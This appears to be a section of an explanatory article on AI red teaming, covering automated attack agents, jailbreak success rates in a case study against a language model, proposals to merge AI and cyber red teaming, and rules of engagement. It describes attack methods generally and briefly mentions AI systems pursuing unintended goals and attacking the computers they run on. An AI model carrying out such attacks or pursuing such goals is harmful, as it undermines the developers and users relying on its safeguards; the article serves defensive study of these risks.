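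Findings also change what the team tests next. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises a list of ways AI agents can fail. The first version, from April 2025, was largely predictions. After a year of tests on deployed agents, the team added seven categories and reports that the tests confirmed some predictions and contradicted others. Human approval of an agent's actions was the safeguard that failed most consistently. Microsoft now recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and approval requests that describe what the agent will actually do instead of relying on the agent's own description.

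### Who does the work when an agent runs the tests

Microsoft's central red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. That is about 1.5 times as many as in 2024, and more than the roughly 80 in the whole period that Bullwinkel and colleagues covered. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but the team can't have tested more than a fraction of the 2,500 in depth.

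Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026, it also announced the External Red Team Alliance, which funds researchers on six continents to develop new safety assessments.

Red teams can also automate part of their work, although in early 2025 NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* summarised an interview-based study that listed "manual" among the five defining characteristics of red teaming. Microsoft had already found fully manual testing impractical and built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates test prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. A person still had to choose and combine its parts in code.

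*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent that takes over this job. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects the attacks, writes and runs the code, scores the results and prepares a report. The operator can also ask it to try something else. Dheekonda and colleagues claim that this reduces the work from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, which provides the platform, so they have a commercial interest in the claim. Dheekonda also co-authored Microsoft's 100-product review.

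Their case study tested one model, Meta's Llama Scout, against 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Another LLM, Kimi K2, generated the attacks and judged whether they had worked.

Dheekonda and colleagues measured the three hours but not the weeks, since they didn't ask experts to do the same job by hand. They acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and they expect a comprehensive assessment to take days. The case study covered a model on its own, so it didn't include the work of understanding an application and its surroundings, which takes up much of the Sandia process.

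An executive who saw only the headline success rate of 85 percent could also easily overestimate how often the model complied. Dheekonda and colleagues classify 401 of the 674 attacks as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals by the model. Full and partial successes together make up only 62 percent. The 85 percent figure matches the number of "findings", 573, which includes 152 of low severity.

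People still decide what to test, how to interpret the findings and how much risk is acceptable. They can also overrule the automated judge, which Dheekonda and colleagues admit may misclassify an answer or exaggerate its severity. Reviewing the findings could become the slowest part of the job. At one minute each, the 573 findings would take one person more than nine hours, about three times as long as the tests. A team that adopted such an agent might need fewer people to assemble attack software and more who can tell whether an answer about medicine or weapons is dangerous.

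Dheekonda and colleagues also cite a study that Pearce and Landers co-wrote, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 LLM security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for manual ones. This is better evidence that automation helps, because it includes a comparison. But the participants worked on preset challenges, so they didn't have to decide which harms mattered.

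Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, worry that automation could harm the red teamers who remain. They point to content moderation, where social media companies introduced automated tools to save money and process more material. Moderators had to keep up with the faster pace, often without more support, and many left. Zhang and colleagues want tools that develop red teamers' skills and leave them in control, for instance by introducing new staff to disturbing material gradually or by producing variations on an expert's prompt.

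They also argue that standard attacks can miss harms that depend on local customs or a particular field. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) similarly said that human experts must supply the first examples and principles before a tool can work in a new field. AI systems can do much more of this work now than in 2025, but a company still needs somebody with the authority to decide which harms it will accept.

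Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into automated tests that engineers can repeat whenever they change an AI agent. The red team then doesn't have to check for the same fault by hand in every new version.

Google has a different reason to automate. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) argues that a red team should build its own attacking agent because criminals are likely to use them, and defenders need to practise against attacks that may finish before a person has read the first alert. He suggests automating one part of each manual exercise, such as reconnaissance, and connecting the parts later. But he expects attackers who choose their targets carefully to hesitate before trusting an unpredictable agent with access that was hard to obtain, so a red team imitating them will still need people who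 can carry out an attack by hand.

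## The proposal to treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper from September 2025, Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming and that the two fields should merge. They see AI as one more technology for cyber red teams to master, as they mastered the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Cyber teams would bring in people who can attack models, and AI teams would adopt the procedures that cyber teams have developed over decades. This goes further than Google's joint exercises, in which a cyber red team and an AI red team work on the same attack. It also goes further than the Sandia approach, which assumes that a full cyber assessment accompanies the AI assessment.

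The case for a merger, like Google's joint exercises, starts from the premise that attackers take the easiest route, so a team that examines only one part of a system doesn't imitate them well. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a car's sign reader may report its best guess even when its confidence is very low, and its speed controller may act on every report. Either design could work if the other component screened out low-confidence guesses, but together they could make the car brake when the reader mistakes a billboard for a road sign.

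Sinha and colleagues support their position with an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported any work to agree on terms beforehand, scan the system, analyse its vulnerabilities or exploit ordinary software.

These figures reflect publications more than practice. Researchers who attack a model on their own computer have no system owner to agree terms with, while Google's red teams follow such terms. The reviewers also had to sort the papers into two groups, which may have made the fields look further apart than they are.

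### What cyber teams would gain

Sinha and colleagues describe three properties that make AI systems fail in ways cyber teams may not expect. Developers use AI for tasks that ordinary software does badly, such as recognising objects, so testers need new tools, such as driving simulators. Models also fail in ways that nobody predicted, sometimes only in rare situations, whereas an ordinary vulnerability often comes from one isolated mistake. The cause of a model's failure is also hard to find. A cyber team would therefore need to run repeated, randomised tests under varied conditions instead of looking for a single error in the code.

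Many AI flaws also have no known fix. Researchers have studied altered pictures that fool image classifiers for more than a decade, with little progress on preventing the errors. Cyber teams usually report a flaw, wait for the fix and then allow publication. If no fix is coming, publication could give attackers a method that works for years.

Cybersecurity has a few problems of this kind too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also want teams to record a general weakness separately from each example of it. "Stickers can make this model misread signs" would be a class of vulnerability, and one particular sticker would be an instance. An owner who blocked that sticker would then know that other stickers could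 still work.

Cyber teams would also have to consider whether a model might harm people's mental health or help someone make a weapon. Sinha and colleagues advise them to consult psychologists, chemists or virologists about these risks.

A less familiar adversary is the AI system itself, if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues thought that such systems posed very little risk, and compared them to corrupt insiders. The subject has since become a higher priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible security projects. Threat models for AI systems that attack the computers they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness.

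### What AI teams would gain

AI teams would gain formal rules of engagement, more realistic adversaries, a way to disclose flaws and better tools. Sinha and colleagues especially criticize how AI teams choose adversaries. Many researchers study jailbreaks, which get a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden, but they often don't specify who would want that content or whether that person could find it with a web search. Cyber teams instead profile likely attackers, much as IDART assessors do, and use information about real incidents to keep the profiles realistic.

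Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Sinha and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without enough coordination. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

Disclosure alone may not lead to a prompt repair, however. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI made its changes only after the researchers published, 90 days after first notifying the company.

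Cyber teams also have large, well-maintained collections of attack software, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that the free tools for AI were mostly research code that nobody maintained regularly.

Some people would rather keep the fields apart, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI's vulnerabilities don't differ in kind from those of other software, even if AI itself does. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of unfamiliar failures and flaws that have no fix. Their practical argument is stronger, since extending existing institutions should cost less than building new ones.

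### AI red teaming in 2024 and since

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues describes in more detail what AI red teams were doing. Three of its five authors also worked on the merger proposal, so the two works are not independent. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises that they found through reports and news stories. Five covered models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers.

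The exercises had little in common. Some companies chose experts, who in two cases worked for six or seven months before the model's release. Others recruited members of the public, who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some of these recruits kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Other exercises used language models to carry out the attacks.

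Every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the company to withhold the model. Only half of the public accounts included specific examples of the behaviour, and none gave the full cost. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

Of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that almost everyone objects to, such as leaks of private data. They thought this balance was wrong, but their search terms included "jailbreak", which probably brought in many papers about forbidden content.

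They also drew up a list of questions for future red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. Three groups of questions cover much of what was missing from the published accounts:

- **Threat model.** Should the exercise illustrate a few vulnerabilities, search for many or measure the risk of one? Why does that vulnerability come first, and how much risk is acceptable?
- **Team composition.** Why did the organisers include these people and leave out others? How many are outsiders? What expertise, incentives and blind spots do they have?
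- **Resources.** How much time and computing power does the team have, and do its resources match the adversary's?

Feffer and colleagues use "threat model" more loosely than a cyber team would. One of their examples, a spelling mistake that makes a model behave unpredictably, requires no adversary.

The survey describes what companies had disclosed by early 2024. Microsoft's review of 100 products and the Japanese trial have since added much more detail, but practice still varies widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises by people and 190 automated methods. It found that the instructions to red teamers differed in 13 ways, including their length, the expertise they required and whether they defined harm. Some publications mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

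Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five real instruction sheets and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the 45 versions in 22,500 attacks against five models. It succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. Including definitions of harm lowered the success rate from 18.7 percent to 15.1 percent.

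Those two comparisons are uncertain because the examples and definitions came with the original five sheets, which also differed in other ways. The evidence about the kind of harm is firmer because the researchers deliberately varied the harm. Changing it shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. A low success rate can therefore reflect the instructions almost as much as the model. Under rules of engagement borrowed from cybersecurity, readers couldn't see this unless the team also published its instructions.

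### The argument from software testing

In November 2024, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa of CISA made a broader argument for borrowing. AI is software, they wrote, so evaluators should build on the testing methods that software developers have used for more than 40 years. They took three supposed peculiarities of AI and found each of them in older software:

- **Danger to people.** In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.
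- **Reliability in new situations.** Automatic braking software has to cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians, whether or not it uses AI.
- **Unpredictable results.** In a race condition, a program carries out operations in the wrong order. This may happen in one run and not in the next, so testers of ordinary software also need repeated trials.

The first two points are convincing, and they mean that AI evaluators can learn a lot from people who test medical devices and brakes. The third is weaker. A race condition may be hard to find, but a programmer who finds it can correct the code, whereas a model that misreads a sign because of a sticker usually has no faulty line to correct.

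Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out a single method for proving in advance how every program will behave. Engineers can still prove useful things about particular programs. Gekker and colleagues recommend such proofs for the infrastructure around AI, for example to guarantee that an agent can't send out more than a set amount of data. These proofs work only for properties that engineers can define exactly, and "recognises every stop sign" is much harder to define than a limit on data.

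Spring and Bawa accept that the tools and technical details differ for AI and argue only that the overall approach should be the same. This position is compatible with the merger proposal. Their definition of AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation fits current practice less well. Taken literally, it would exclude the work that NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft do on their own products.

### Questioning the plan as well as the product

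Majumdar and colleagues agree that AI red teams should learn from cybersecurity, but in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (July 2025) they argue that cyber red teams have themselves narrowed the original idea of red teaming. They trace that idea to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, and to later military units that challenged accepted opinions, such as Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side"), which Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 war. A red team in this tradition can ask whether a plan is a good idea, as well as how an enemy might defeat it.

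Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine an AI system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI, whom the system will affect and what it must never do. During design, the team considers whether people might rely on the system too much. During maintenance, it checks whether staff have begun to ignore real alarms because of false ones. At retirement, it looks for people or other systems that still depend on the system.

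Many of these questions call for non-technical staff. Majumdar and colleagues suggest involving managers, lawyers and risk specialists, along with policy experts who can spot conflicts with regulations and ethicists who can spot conflicts of values. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* proposes public exercises that focus on communities' concerns, according to Digital Government Hub's summary of the same title. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a NIST pilot exercise in late 2024 to which the organisers invited ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as well as technical specialists.

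The wider approach has drawbacks. Feffer and colleagues had complained that red teaming lacked a clear scope, and a version that covers every stage, department and social effect would be even harder to define. A red team would also need unusual authority to tell a company not to build a product, and an outside security firm on a two-week testing contract probably wouldn't have it. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework but don't report results from using it.

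They also write that cyber practices may not transfer well because AI systems behave probabilistically and have complex social effects. This doubt about their own proposal applies even more to the merger.

### Harms without an adversary

The process used in cyber red teaming can help a team run an AI exercise, whatever harm the team is looking for. A team that tests a chatbot for biased answers still needs permission, an agreed scope, a log of what it did and someone who will fix the faults. The published AI exercises often lacked these things or didn't mention them, and cyber teams have decades of experience with them.

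The process is less helpful when a team has to choose what to test. Sinha and colleagues advise AI teams to profile attackers and prioritize the vulnerabilities they are likely to exploit. A fault that nobody would exploit would rank last by this method, however much damage it did.

A machine-learning system can cause harm without an attacker whose goal, knowledge and budget a threat model could describe. If developers trained a road-sign reader mostly on pictures of clean, new signs, it would work less well in districts where the authorities don't replace worn signs, and people there would face a greater risk of accidents. If the reader worked so well that drivers stopped looking at signs themselves, its rare mistakes would become more dangerous.

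Microsoft's red team deals with part of this problem by replacing the attacker with an ordinary user. This works when one person's use of the system can reveal the harm, as with the image generator that produced stereotypes. It wouldn't reveal the drivers' change of habit, which might take months.

Other methods suit these cases better. Ordinary software testing could find the worn signs if the testers scored each district separately, and Sandia's performance assessment includes a similar check. Researchers would have to observe drivers on the road to find out whether they have stopped looking. The AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* reports that NIST made this distinction in its pilot by separately running model tests with preset prompts, red teaming with 51 participants, and field tests that imitated realistic use.

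Sinha and colleagues include harms to the public among the risks of AI, so a merged team could still consider them. But they also note that cyber red teams mainly consider harm to organisations. The system owner and the red team negotiate the rules of engagement without the people who live near the worn signs. Majumdar and colleagues' proposal is most useful here, because it brings in people who might ask about those residents before the scope is settled.

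### What rules of engagement for AI should contain

NIST's 2008 guide to security testing gives AI teams a starting point. Its template covers the purpose and scope of a test, the staff, schedule and permitted activities, and how the team will handle data and incidents. The people accountable for the test then sign it. The AI Research Center recommends keeping this structure and adding details that matter for AI. Sinha and colleagues list the duties that the system owner and the red team owe each other, while Gekker and colleagues propose specifications for the most demanding exercises, against attackers with the resources of a major state. Together, their recommendations cover ten subjects:

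| Subject | What the parties should settle | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the results will be used to decide, and who will decide it | The AI Research Center |
| System | The exact version, settings, instructions, filters, memory and connected tools | The AI Research Center |
| Adversary | Which attackers the team will imitate, and which matter most | All three |
| Permission | Which methods the team may use, and what is out of bounds | All three |
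| Resources | The team's size, expertise, budget and time | Gekker and colleagues |
| Evidence | What the team will record, and how it will judge success | The AI Research Center |
| Stopping | When the team must stop, and who can order it to | The AI Research Center |
| Testers | Legal protection, and support for people who see disturbing material | Sinha and colleagues; The AI Research Center |
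| Disclosure | Who will tell other affected companies, and when the team may publish | Sinha and colleagues; The AI Research Center |
| Repair | How the owner will act on the findings, and when the team will test again | Gekker and colleagues; The AI Research Center |

The AI Research Center puts the decision first because a test can produce a striking failure that nobody is responsible for acting on. It also wants the parties to define success before they see any results, as the Japanese guide recommends. Otherwise, a team could count a vague or useless answer as a successful attack.

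The AI Research Center wants the parties to decide beforehand, as part of the stopping rules, whether the team may continue after a serious discovery or must save the evidence and wait for permission. For example, if testers find that a chatbot reveals customers' medical records, they could learn more by continuing, but they would also see more records.

Legal protection is a particular concern for outside researchers. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect people who test models in good faith. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports that the attorney David Patariu told a security conference in 2026 that results, not good intentions, matter legally. Testers therefore have good reason to get permission in writing.

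One objection is that detailed rules would make testers less inventive. The AI Research Center replies that the rules should set the limits of the exercise and leave testers free to choose their attacks within them. Rules can still be too restrictive, as Robbins and colleagues warned in 2007. Gekker and colleagues want teams that imitate a major state to be able to deploy malware, deceive employees and test physical security. They also suggest giving these teams passwords and inside knowledge that such a state could obtain. *AI Integrity* describes a way to introduce such exercises gradually, giving the red team full access and plenty of time in the first rounds and less of both in later ones.

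Gekker and colleagues give sample repair deadlines of two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by another test. These deadlines would be hard to meet for an AI flaw with no known repair, so the rules might instead require the owner to limit what the model can do until somebody finds a repair.

According to Gekker and colleagues, no standard specifications for red teaming at this level existed as of July 2026. The experts they consulted ranked creating such specifications second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers and could profit from such a standard. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the recommendations.
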